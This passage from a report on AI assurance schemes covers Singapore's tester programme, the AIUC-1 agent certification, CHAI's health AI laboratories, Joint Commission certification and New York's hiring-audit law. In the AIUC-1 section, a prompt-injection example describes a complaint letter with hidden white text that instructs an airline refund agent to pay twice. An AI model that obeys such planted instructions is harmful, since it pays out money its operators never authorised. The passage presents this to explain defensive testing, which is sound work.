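A tester that adopts a free public method does not have to develop its own, and its clients may already know the terms. Testers that take part in the programmes can also gain experience to use in their own products. Resaro worked on the Singapore pilot and draws on that experience in its commercial method, the AI Solutions Quality Index. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes the index as using a five-level scale instead of pass or fail, with separate quality indicators for each use. The public method did not define what counts as good, and Resaro can charge for a way to decide. Testers in the sandbox also meet customers and influence the guidance that the foundation may later use to judge them.

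However, a careless competitor can download the same documents, run the Starter Kit's tests in an afternoon, cite IMDA in its report and charge half the price. If customers cannot tell its report from a thorough one, the thorough firm loses business by doing the extra work. A free method can therefore improve honest firms' work while making weak firms look better than they are.

Accreditation helps the better firms only if weaker ones find it hard to get. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) named six organisations that had shown interest in AI TAP in May, and five of them made up the first group in October. The sixth, Asenion, may not have applied or may still be under review, so these numbers do not show how strict the foundation is. Buyers could judge that better if the foundation published how many applications it refused.

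Demand for evidence of AI assurance is growing in Britain even without a public scheme. techUK reports that investors ask for this evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing departments have begun to write AI governance into contracts. Such customers can make a company open its records to a tester or lose the deal, which is leverage that neither government has offered testers. These customers still have to judge the tester themselves. A British firm that wants an official mark for testing generative AI applications can apply to Singapore's programme if it commits to doing business there.

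## AIUC-1: a private standard for AI agents built on public frameworks

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation writes guidance and approves testers but leaves the testing to them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up in the United States, does more of the work itself. It launched a private standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that the company also approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

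AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the airline's question than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it covers what an agent does as well as how the seller manages it. It also borrows heavily from public work, and its controls map to MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, two open catalogues of threats to AI systems. The accounting firm Sensiba says AIUC-1 puts ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into practice. KPMG says that the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and the law firm Orrick helped develop it.

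### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. AIUC included the text of the standard as of 15 July, which has 51 requirements in six categories.

| Category | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent |
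| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each kind of system change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC decides which of the 51 requirements apply to each agent based on the agent's capabilities, design and setting. AIUC's submission marks at least five requirements as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to intervene in real time. Each requirement has its own list of controls, divided into "shoulds" and "mays".

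In the airline example, the requirement on unsafe tool calls, D003, means that the seller should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional (a "may"). An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if no employee checks refunds before they are paid, as long as they are under a cap that the seller sets.

### Tests, renewals and revisions

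A seller starts by choosing which agents to submit for certification. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. AIUC's team then looks for gaps and works with the seller to close them. An outside auditor examines the controls, using evidence that can include production code, system settings and logs as well as written policies. AIUC runs the technical tests, receives the auditor's report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

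The whole AIUC-1 certification process takes four to eight weeks according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and four to ten according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Sensiba's timetable for ISO/IEC 42001 is six to eight months. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a single agent takes less work to examine than a company's management of AI. But AIUC also helps the agent's seller prepare for a decision that AIUC itself will make. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of AI management systems from advising their own clients in this way.

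An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Six requirements call for outside tests on that schedule, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. Quarterly testing suits software better than the yearly audit visit required for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

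AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Early in 2026 it merged two requirements into others, and *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the January revision added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks within months, which international standards bodies rarely manage. But two certificates issued six months apart may cover different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version applies. AIUC publishes a log of the changes.

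### One control, from NIST's taxonomy to the auditor's file

Requirement B001, on testing against attacks, directly cites NIST's AI 100-2, a public taxonomy that names and defines the kinds of attacks on machine learning. One kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a passenger might attach a complaint letter to a refund request, with a line in white type telling the agent to refund the full fare twice.

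B001 calls for the seller to write its own taxonomy of such risks, "for example" by drawing on NIST's, and to fit it to the agent's design and use. The tests are based on this taxonomy and should be run at least once a quarter. They should include prompt injections, attempts to persuade the agent to break its rules, and simulated malicious use of its tools. For the airline, testers would send the agent a batch of doctored complaint letters and count the refunds it issued.

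Under the control text, the seller should also keep records that an auditor can inspect. These cover the test cases, the methods, the outcomes, and a named owner and deadline for each problem found. If one doctored letter worked, for example, the file should contain the letter, the fix and the date.

In the submission, AIUC works through its own refund example. The seller shows the transaction limits, the call records and the settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can call. Separately, outside testers try to make the agent act without authority, under requirement D004. The report then states the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and remaining risk. AIUC says the institution using the agent, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

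B001 matches NIST's AI 100-2 only at the lowest of the four levels, shared vocabulary, and even use of that vocabulary is only suggested. The control names the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, although AIUC's list of sources gives the March 2025 edition. B001 matches Measure 2.7 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework at the higher level of requirements, because it requires quarterly attacks by outsiders. A match at the third level is impossible because neither NIST document contains a test procedure that AIUC could copy. The fourth level would require AIUC and a government institute to test many of the same agents, and AIUC's submission describes no such comparison.

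The standard is weakest in its two "society" requirements, which cover subjects that government institutes test. The main evidence for these requirements is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is understandable, because a company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model cannot run a bioweapons evaluation, but it means the auditor records what the developer reports about its own product. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society categories, where paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements.

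### What 300 clean tests support

None of the published requirements or controls fixes a number of tests or a maximum failure rate. Suppose that a tester puts the airline's agent through 300 conversations and finds no false refund. Suppose also that the conversations are independent of one another and representative of real use. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

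(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

An agent that fails more than about 1% of the time would pass the whole test less than one time in twenty. One that fails slightly less often could plausibly pass, so a clean result is still compatible with up to about 1,000 false refunds in 100,000 uses. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that.

For a quick estimate, statisticians divide three by the number of clean tests.

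| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures possible in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The first row matters even to someone who ran 300 tests. If the tester wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the agent responds to all ten wordings alike, the results count as only 30 tests. Sensiba describes sellers fixing the weaknesses that testing reveals before certification. After such fixes, the tester needs new conversations, because a clean second run on the same 300 would mainly show that the seller had fixed those.

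Attackers undermine the calculation more seriously because they do not behave like a random sample of passengers, so the failure rate among ordinary passengers does not measure the threat they pose. If one phrasing in 10,000 triggers a false refund, 300 random tests have about a 3 percent chance of hitting it. A fraudster with a script can try phrasings all week, then reuse the one that works and sell it to others.

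A good tester will therefore attack the agent the way the fraudster would, changing tactics after each refusal. This is far better at finding holes, and B001 rightly calls for it. But the results are no longer a representative sample, so a clean report shows that testers of a certain skill found no holes in a certain time, and doesn't establish a 1 percent bound. Buyers need both kinds of test, with the results reported separately.

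Updates further weaken the evidence. Four quarters of 300 tests each without a failure would make 1,200 tests and lower the bound to 0.25 percent, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that many changes should prompt a fresh assessment, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions and the emergence of a new kind of attack. Under AIUC-1, the seller must test important changes internally and record who approved them. But if the seller swaps the model the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before the next scheduled outside test.

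### The accountants' offering and the first certified companies

American business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant assesses the supplier's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report might show that the seller of the airline's agent cuts off former employees' access to its servers, but it does not cover whether a passenger can talk the agent into a refund.

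In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that fills this gap. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. "First" and "comprehensive" are the sellers' own words, but the two assessments do complement each other, because an agent with good defences is still unsafe on a badly run server.

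AIUC probably gains more from the arrangement than the accountants do, because its certificate now comes with the name of a body that purchasing departments know. The AICPA is a professional association, so its support is not formal government recognition. Accountants can lose their licences for careless work, which is a safeguard for the SOC 2 half but not for AIUC's own technical tests. However, Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

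Both sets of criteria are also changing. The AICPA opened a consultation on the SOC 2 criteria in the same month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

Early holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include UiPath, an office-automation software company audited by Schellman. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to have an AI capability certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. These categories are narrow, so many more companies will be able to claim they were first in theirs.

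None of these companies is certified as a whole. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one, which agents to submit, and which tools and data connections to include. He suggests that buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results. If the airline bought an agent with a payment tool that the seller added after the audit, the certificate would provide little evidence about how the agent handles refunds.

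### Two meanings of "accredited"

AIUC's auditors are mostly established firms. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. BSI audits operational controls as one part of the certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor in November.

Schellman and Sensiba also hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, the American national accreditor, so each firm can call itself accredited in two quite different senses.

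| | National accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Accreditation for AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | ANAB, UKAS or another accreditation body | AIUC |
| Does the approver own the standard? | No | Yes |
| Who issues the certificate | The accredited firm | AIUC |
| Who checks the approver | Accreditors from other countries | No external accreditation body |

Before accrediting Sensiba, ANAB examined the firm's certification policies, its procedures and how it carried them out, according to Sensiba's announcement. ANAB had no certificate of its own to sell. AIUC needs enough auditors to serve its customers, and it alone judges whether they are good enough. Its approval may be just as thorough as ANAB's, and it has some reason to be strict, but outsiders have to trust that it is.

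The larger omission is that accrediting the auditors leaves AIUC's own decisions unexamined. AIUC is the certifier in AIUC-1 because it makes the final decision on certificates. An accreditation body could assess it against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as it does other certifiers. AIUC would then have to explain to an outsider how it keeps its certificate decisions separate from its advice to sellers, its testing and its insurance business.

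### Insurance as an incentive

The seller chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. AIUC's founders argue that if AIUC certifies a bad agent and insures it, AIUC bears the losses directly because it must pay the claims. The Gujarat auditors had no such exposure, and neither does a lenient certifier of websites, which loses nothing when a visitor gets junk mail.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project pooled data on medical malpractice claims and used it to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. For AI agents, the paper argues that insurers should consider test results and the standards a customer has passed when setting prices. An insurer that relied on bad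 tests would misprice its policies and lose money to competitors with better tests.

Trout and several of the co-authors work for AIUC, and the others come from insurers, universities, research groups and AI companies. The report states that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. One of its recommendations is that governments recognise effective private standards in their guidance or purchasing rules, which would benefit AIUC.

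The strength of this incentive, and so of the founders' argument, depends on how much of the losses AIUC itself bears. A company that sells insurance may pay the claims itself, or it may act as a broker and earn commission on policies that another insurer underwrites. If a broker earned, for example, a fixed $1.5 million a year and up to $1 million more when claims stayed low, a $20 million claim would cost the underwriter up to $20 million and the broker at most $1 million. The broker would also risk losing the underwriter's business, which could matter more.

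Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. The comparison is fair as far as payment goes, but rating agencies did not sell insurance on the bonds they rated, so AIUC has at least some reason for caution that they lacked.

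Even an insurer that bears the whole loss may be a poor guardian of accuracy, for several reasons:

- *Claims arrive late.* Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so models built on past losses will always lag. An insurer may not learn that a test was worthless until the agents it covered are obsolete.
- *Much harm never becomes a claim.* A passenger whom the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund will probably give up. The insurer has no financial reason to care whether the test would have caught it.
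- *Insurers can protect themselves in other ways.* They can raise premiums, cap payouts or exclude a risk. Trout and colleagues themselves recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider that many customers share. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments.
- *Insurers have not shown much skill at this so far.* Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but Trout and colleagues also read them as a sign that underwriters underestimate the risk.

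An insurer's interests only partly overlap with the airline's, because the insurer needs its prices to be right on average, while the airline needs the certificate on its own agent to be right.

Insurance claims data could settle much of this argument. If certified agents cause fewer losses than comparable uncertified agents at similar levels of use, the certificate is informative by Edelman's test. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents, which could supply the figures if insurers recorded each agent's certification status. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC reports no such comparison, but it discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

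### Carnegie Mellon's framework

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a third-party assessment that involves no certificate or insurance policy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out five design requirements, based on gaps the researchers found in existing tools. An assessment should examine both the process behind a system and its outcomes, cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, and recommend concrete improvements. There should also be evidence that the assessment method is usable and effective, which few AI assessment schemes require of their own methods.

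Their prototype has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system through monitoring it in use. An interview guide gives the assessor questions for each group. A *maturity matrix* describes good practice at each stage, so the assessor can grade both the work and its results. The fourth part is a template for the final report, modelled on business accounting.

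The two methods would probably find different problems with the airline's agent. AIUC-1's quarterly attacks are much more likely to find the doctored letter that yields a double refund. The Carnegie Mellon interviews would include people AIUC-1 does not require anyone to consult, such as passengers and the staff who handle their complaints. These interviews might reveal that the agent follows its rules perfectly but that the rules make it nearly impossible for a bereaved passenger to get money back. The Carnegie Mellon assessor would also ask why the airline wanted an agent for this job at all.

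Kim and colleagues call their method "assurance" because they see audits as mostly retrospective and punitive, and want assessors to work with a system's makers while they can still change it. AIUC similarly helps with closing gaps. In both cases, an assessor who recommended a fix is badly placed to judge whether it worked, though in Carnegie Mellon's version no certificate depends on that judgment. The paper also defines a third party more loosely than usual. It requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which, read literally, would allow assessors from another department of the same company.

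Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The framework worked in both organisations and uncovered problems specific to each system. But the researchers applied their own method, so the trials could not show whether someone else with the same documents would find the same problems. The team also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, whose outside view of the framework it describes as shallower than the trials. The researchers say that larger and longer studies are still necessary, and they do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

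## The Coalition for Health AI: private assurance when government support is withdrawn

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American hospitals, universities and technology companies, had substantial government backing at first, unlike AIUC, which built its certificate for AI agents without any. Two federal health officials sat on CHAI's board and co-wrote its plan for a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. In October 2025, under a new administration, leaders of the same federal department warned that CHAI could become a cartel. By then CHAI had dropped the laboratory network and shifted its focus to how hospitals manage the AI they buy.

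### The plan for a network of laboratories

CHAI started in 2021 and relaunched as a non-profit organisation in March 2024. Shortly before the relaunch, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) argued that medicine had guidance on evaluating AI but no national mechanism for applying it to particular models. Its nine authors included Brian Anderson, now CHAI's chief executive, and two officials of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS): Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The paper suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. CHAI soon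 expected to have about 30 laboratories within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, supported the effort. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that the agency lacked the staff to police AI and that Califf saw private testing as a way around the shortage. But the laboratories never had formal recognition, and CHAI said they were not part of any government regulatory process.

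CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* proposes that laboratories test health AI tools. For a tool that warns nurses when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a laboratory would measure the tool's accuracy overall and for different groups of patients, simulate its use in a hospital, study whether staff found it usable, and keep monitoring it after deployment. Much of the testing would use old patient records. For example, the laboratory could give the tool a patient's record up to noon and check whether it predicted the sepsis that doctors diagnosed that night.

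The records would come from hospitals. In May 2025 CHAI announced a small version of this arrangement, in which the medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse supplied de-identified data on heart failure. A company called BeeKeeper AI could run different vendors' algorithms on the data inside a secure platform.

Small hospitals had the most to gain from the laboratories because they have few cases of their own to test a tool on. If a rural hospital has records of 15 sepsis cases, a detection tool might catch 12 of them, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 to 96 percent, so the tool could be missing almost half of cases or hardly any. If a laboratory pooled 300 cases and the tool caught the same share, the interval would shrink to about 75 to 84 percent. The pooled figure might still be wrong for a hospital with much older patients than average, which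 is one reason CHAI wanted the laboratories to complement local checks, not replace them.

Old records also cannot show whether nurses act on a warning, or whether acting on it helps patients. Shamim Nemati, a professor at the University of California San Diego, told Reader he would prefer government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. Anderson replied that testing on old records would cost less.

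CHAI drafted its rules for certifying laboratories in late 2024 with ANAB, an American accreditor. The rules combined ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, with requirements drawn from FDA guidance on the quality of real-world health data. In terms of the four levels of match, they would have matched the FDA guidance's requirements for test data, but they would not have set limits on a tool's errors, for example how many sepsis cases it may miss.

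### The model card

CHAI planned to publish the laboratories' results in a public registry, using a standard form called a model card, which it compares to the nutrition label on food. According to Miliard's Healthcare IT News article *CHAI*, the draft card covered the developer's name and the tool's intended uses, intended patients, performance, security credentials, maintenance needs, known risks and biases, and unsuitable uses.

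The card followed a federal text more closely than the laboratory rules did. CHAI designed it so that vendors of electronic health records could use it to comply with HTI-1, a transparency rule from Tripathi's office. Tripathi had said that industry should decide what goes into model cards, and he had also sat on CHAI's board. These ties made it easier to match the card to the rule, but they also gave critics a reason to see CHAI as a regulator in disguise.

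A hospital can use the card without a laboratory by asking the vendor to fill it in. The card still makes products easier to compare and omissions easier to spot. But the vendor supplies the performance figures, so the completed card is a first-party declaration, even though a third party designed the form. For example, the sepsis vendor could truthfully report 80 percent from the hospital where its tool did best.

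### Competitors as judges

Reader reported objections from start-ups and their investors within days of CHAI's launch in March 2024. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran the Mayo Clinic's data and AI business, thought major universities were likely to host the laboratories. Many universities develop AI themselves or with large technology companies. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that several of the proposed reviewers ran AI incubators whose products could compete with those under review. Her concern was realistic, though her firm had its own interest in the matter because it backs start-ups. In *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, Fox quotes Halamka as saying that Mayo already had a laboratory that tested both commercial algorithms and its own.

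A laboratory that belongs to a competitor has reason to be too strict with a rival's tool and too lenient with its own, whereas the auditors in Gujarat were too lenient towards the plants that paid them. CHAI's draft rules required laboratories to disclose such conflicts. Disclosure would warn a hospital that a grade might be biased but would not give it a more reliable one. CHAI could have barred laboratories from testing products that compete with their hosts', or had a second laboratory repeat a sample of the tests. A ban would have excluded well-equipped laboratories from those tests, because the big academic hospitals that develop AI are also the ones with the data and the experts.

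Other critics worried about who would write the standards. Punit Soni, who runs the start-up Suki AI, told Reader that working only with technology giants increased the risk of *regulatory capture*, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can benefit without cheating, because a company that already employs a compliance team can meet an expensive requirement more easily.

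Anderson invited smaller companies to join and have their say. CHAI's co-founder Michael Pencina told Fierce Healthcare that large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on the board, and that hundreds of members were start-ups. CHAI's later slides showed that 75 percent of its members were from industry and that 24 percent of those were start-ups, or about 18 percent of all members. These figures are evidence against the charge that CHAI excluded small companies, but they don't address the concern that a laboratory might grade a rival's product. The network never operated, so nobody could compare the grades that host institutions gave their own products with those they gave to others.

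Republican lawmakers took up the objections in a letter of 18 June 2024, cautioning the FDA against outsourcing its work to CHAI. Within about three weeks, Tripathi and Tazbaz had left their non-voting seats on CHAI's board. Tripathi said his new role as HHS's chief AI officer could create conflicts of interest, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Neither mentioned the letter, but the timing suggests it may have played a part. Staff from both officials' agencies stayed in contact with the working groups, according to CHAI's *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024). In December, four House Republicans asked HHS to withdraw its support for the laboratories, objecting especially to ones that would charge fees and consist of competing companies.

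### How the laboratories ended

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the most detailed account. When about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still discussing who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

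Anderson dates the collapse to around the start of President Trump's second term, in early 2025, and attributes it to demand. CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses most wanted help before buying a tool, but they cared more about monitoring the tools they already had. One wealthy hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

If he is right, the laboratories failed for a commercial reason, before the new administration publicly turned against CHAI. His explanation is plausible, because a hospital cannot learn from a test before purchase whether its sepsis tool has deteriorated since the last update. But the new administration had also made federal money or a federal requirement for the laboratories much less likely, and either could have created the missing demand. The evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

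CHAI's next scheme was to vet *assurance resource providers*, its term for companies that help hospitals oversee AI. One of them, Signal1, signed a certification agreement in October 2025. By February 2026 CHAI was rebranding the programme, and Signal1 said CHAI had asked the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. A hospital that had chosen a supplier partly for this certification would have had reason to feel let down.

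### "They don't speak for us"

The Trump administration broke publicly with CHAI in October 2025, when Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. "They don't speak for us," he said, in remarks that Becker's Hospital Review repeats in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He feared that start-ups would feel they had to join CHAI to compete. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors", an objection Yoo had raised the year before.

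O'Neill and the new FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, then wrote in the Washington Examiner that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

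Little changed legally, because CHAI had no official status. But its standards no longer seemed likely to become the government's, a prospect that had been a good reason to join early. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left after the criticism. Anderson said the article surprised him because CHAI had met with several parts of the department that year at the administration's request.

### What continued through the Joint Commission

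CHAI had already found another partner in the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. In health care, "accreditation" usually means examining a hospital, which elsewhere would count as certification. The two organisations announced their partnership in June 2025 and published joint guidance on 17 September (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*), three weeks before Kennedy's post.

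Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. A hospital buying the sepsis tool should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will check it on a sample representative of the hospital's own patients. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should test it regularly, and more often than it would test scheduling software.

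The Joint Commission reviewed the NIST AI RMF and other frameworks while preparing the guidance. The guidance shares vocabulary and themes with NIST's framework but does not match its elements to NIST's subcategories. It also recommends CHAI's model card as "a great way" to collect information on risks and bias, and cites CHAI's planned registry as an example of incident reporting. This gave CHAI a way to bring its tools into hospitals that did not depend on HHS.

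CHAI published detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on them in early June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate covers organisations and does not validate any product. Applicants pay a fee that depends on their type and size.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, received the first certificate, which it announced on 29 July. Certification took three weeks, though the group had been using its governance system for four years, according to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026).

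The assessor examined individual AI tools as well as policies. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) describes the *tracer* method, which the Joint Commission also uses in ordinary hospital surveys. The assessor picks a tool from the hospital's inventory, asks for its vendor contract, its risk assessment and the data the hospital used to evaluate it, then talks to the staff who use it. Because the assessor chooses the tool, the hospital cannot simply present its best one.

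Tracing covers only a sample of tools, so it can miss problems. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 100 AI tools never had a proper evaluation. An assessor who traces one tool at random has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and one who traces five still has a 58 percent chance. The assessor also checks only whether the hospital evaluated a tool, such as one that detects sepsis, and does not measure how many cases the tool misses.

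Uptake is still small. Hackensack Meridian appears to be the only certified organisation publicly named, whereas the Joint Commission accredits or certifies more than 22,000, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Anderson says many of CHAI's hospital members are preparing to apply, and six months is too short to judge a voluntary certificate. CHAI already has competition from URAC, another private accreditor, which made its first three awards in August, according to Pennic (2026) in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*.

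The Joint Commission's reputation comes partly from the government, which accepts its ordinary accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions. The government does not recognize the AI certificate in this way, but a patient who sees both on a hospital's website is unlikely to know the difference.

### The FDA's outside reviewers

The FDA has used private reviewers for decades, but on very different terms. Under a 1997 law, it accredits outside organisations to review applications for some low- and moderate-risk medical devices. These applications must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker chooses and pays the reviewer, which examines the evidence and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision.

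| | FDA's outside reviewers | CHAI's planned laboratories | Joint Commission's AI certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | An application for one device | One AI model | How an organisation manages AI |
| Who makes the final decision | The FDA | The hospital buying the model | The Joint Commission |
| Result of failure | The maker can't sell the device on that application | A poor public report | No certificate |

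Because the maker chooses the reviewer, the reviewer has the same incentive to be lenient as in Gujarat, but a lenient reviewer still has to persuade the agency. The law also bars reviewers that design, make or sell devices, or that have financial ties to companies that do. This would probably exclude a hospital that sells its own diagnostic software, so the rule addresses Yoo's objection more firmly than CHAI's disclosure requirement would have.

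The FDA's arrangement could not have replaced the laboratories, because it does not cover software outside the definition of a medical device, such as most scheduling and billing tools, and a review before sale provides little evidence of how a tool performs two years later in a particular hospital.

Private adoption has worked best where hospitals could act on their own authority. A hospital can demand a completed model card before it signs a contract, train its nurses, and stop using a tool that performs badly. None of this needs federal permission, so the hostility from HHS did not prevent it. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission designed its certificate to suit small rural clinics as well as large hospital groups.

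A clinic with 15 sepsis cases cannot find out on its own how well the tool works, however good its governance. It would need someone to pool the data, pay for the test and make the vendor take part. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) compares the problem with hiring doctors. Hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of examining each doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. Hughes reported in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (December 2026) that Anderson considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy, and that several states have begun setting up their own test programmes.

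## New York City's hiring law: required audits without accredited auditors

The Joint Commission's AI certificate is voluntary for hospitals, but New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. However, nobody accredits the auditors, and the law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool, however bad its audit results are.

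### What employers have to do

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law does not cover software that only searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

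Suppose an airline buys software that scores applicants for jobs at its New York office. The airline, not the software's maker, has to arrange the audit, because the city has authority over local employers but not over vendors based elsewhere. The airline must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before it uses the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city. The notice explains how to ask for a different selection process, though the airline need not offer one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

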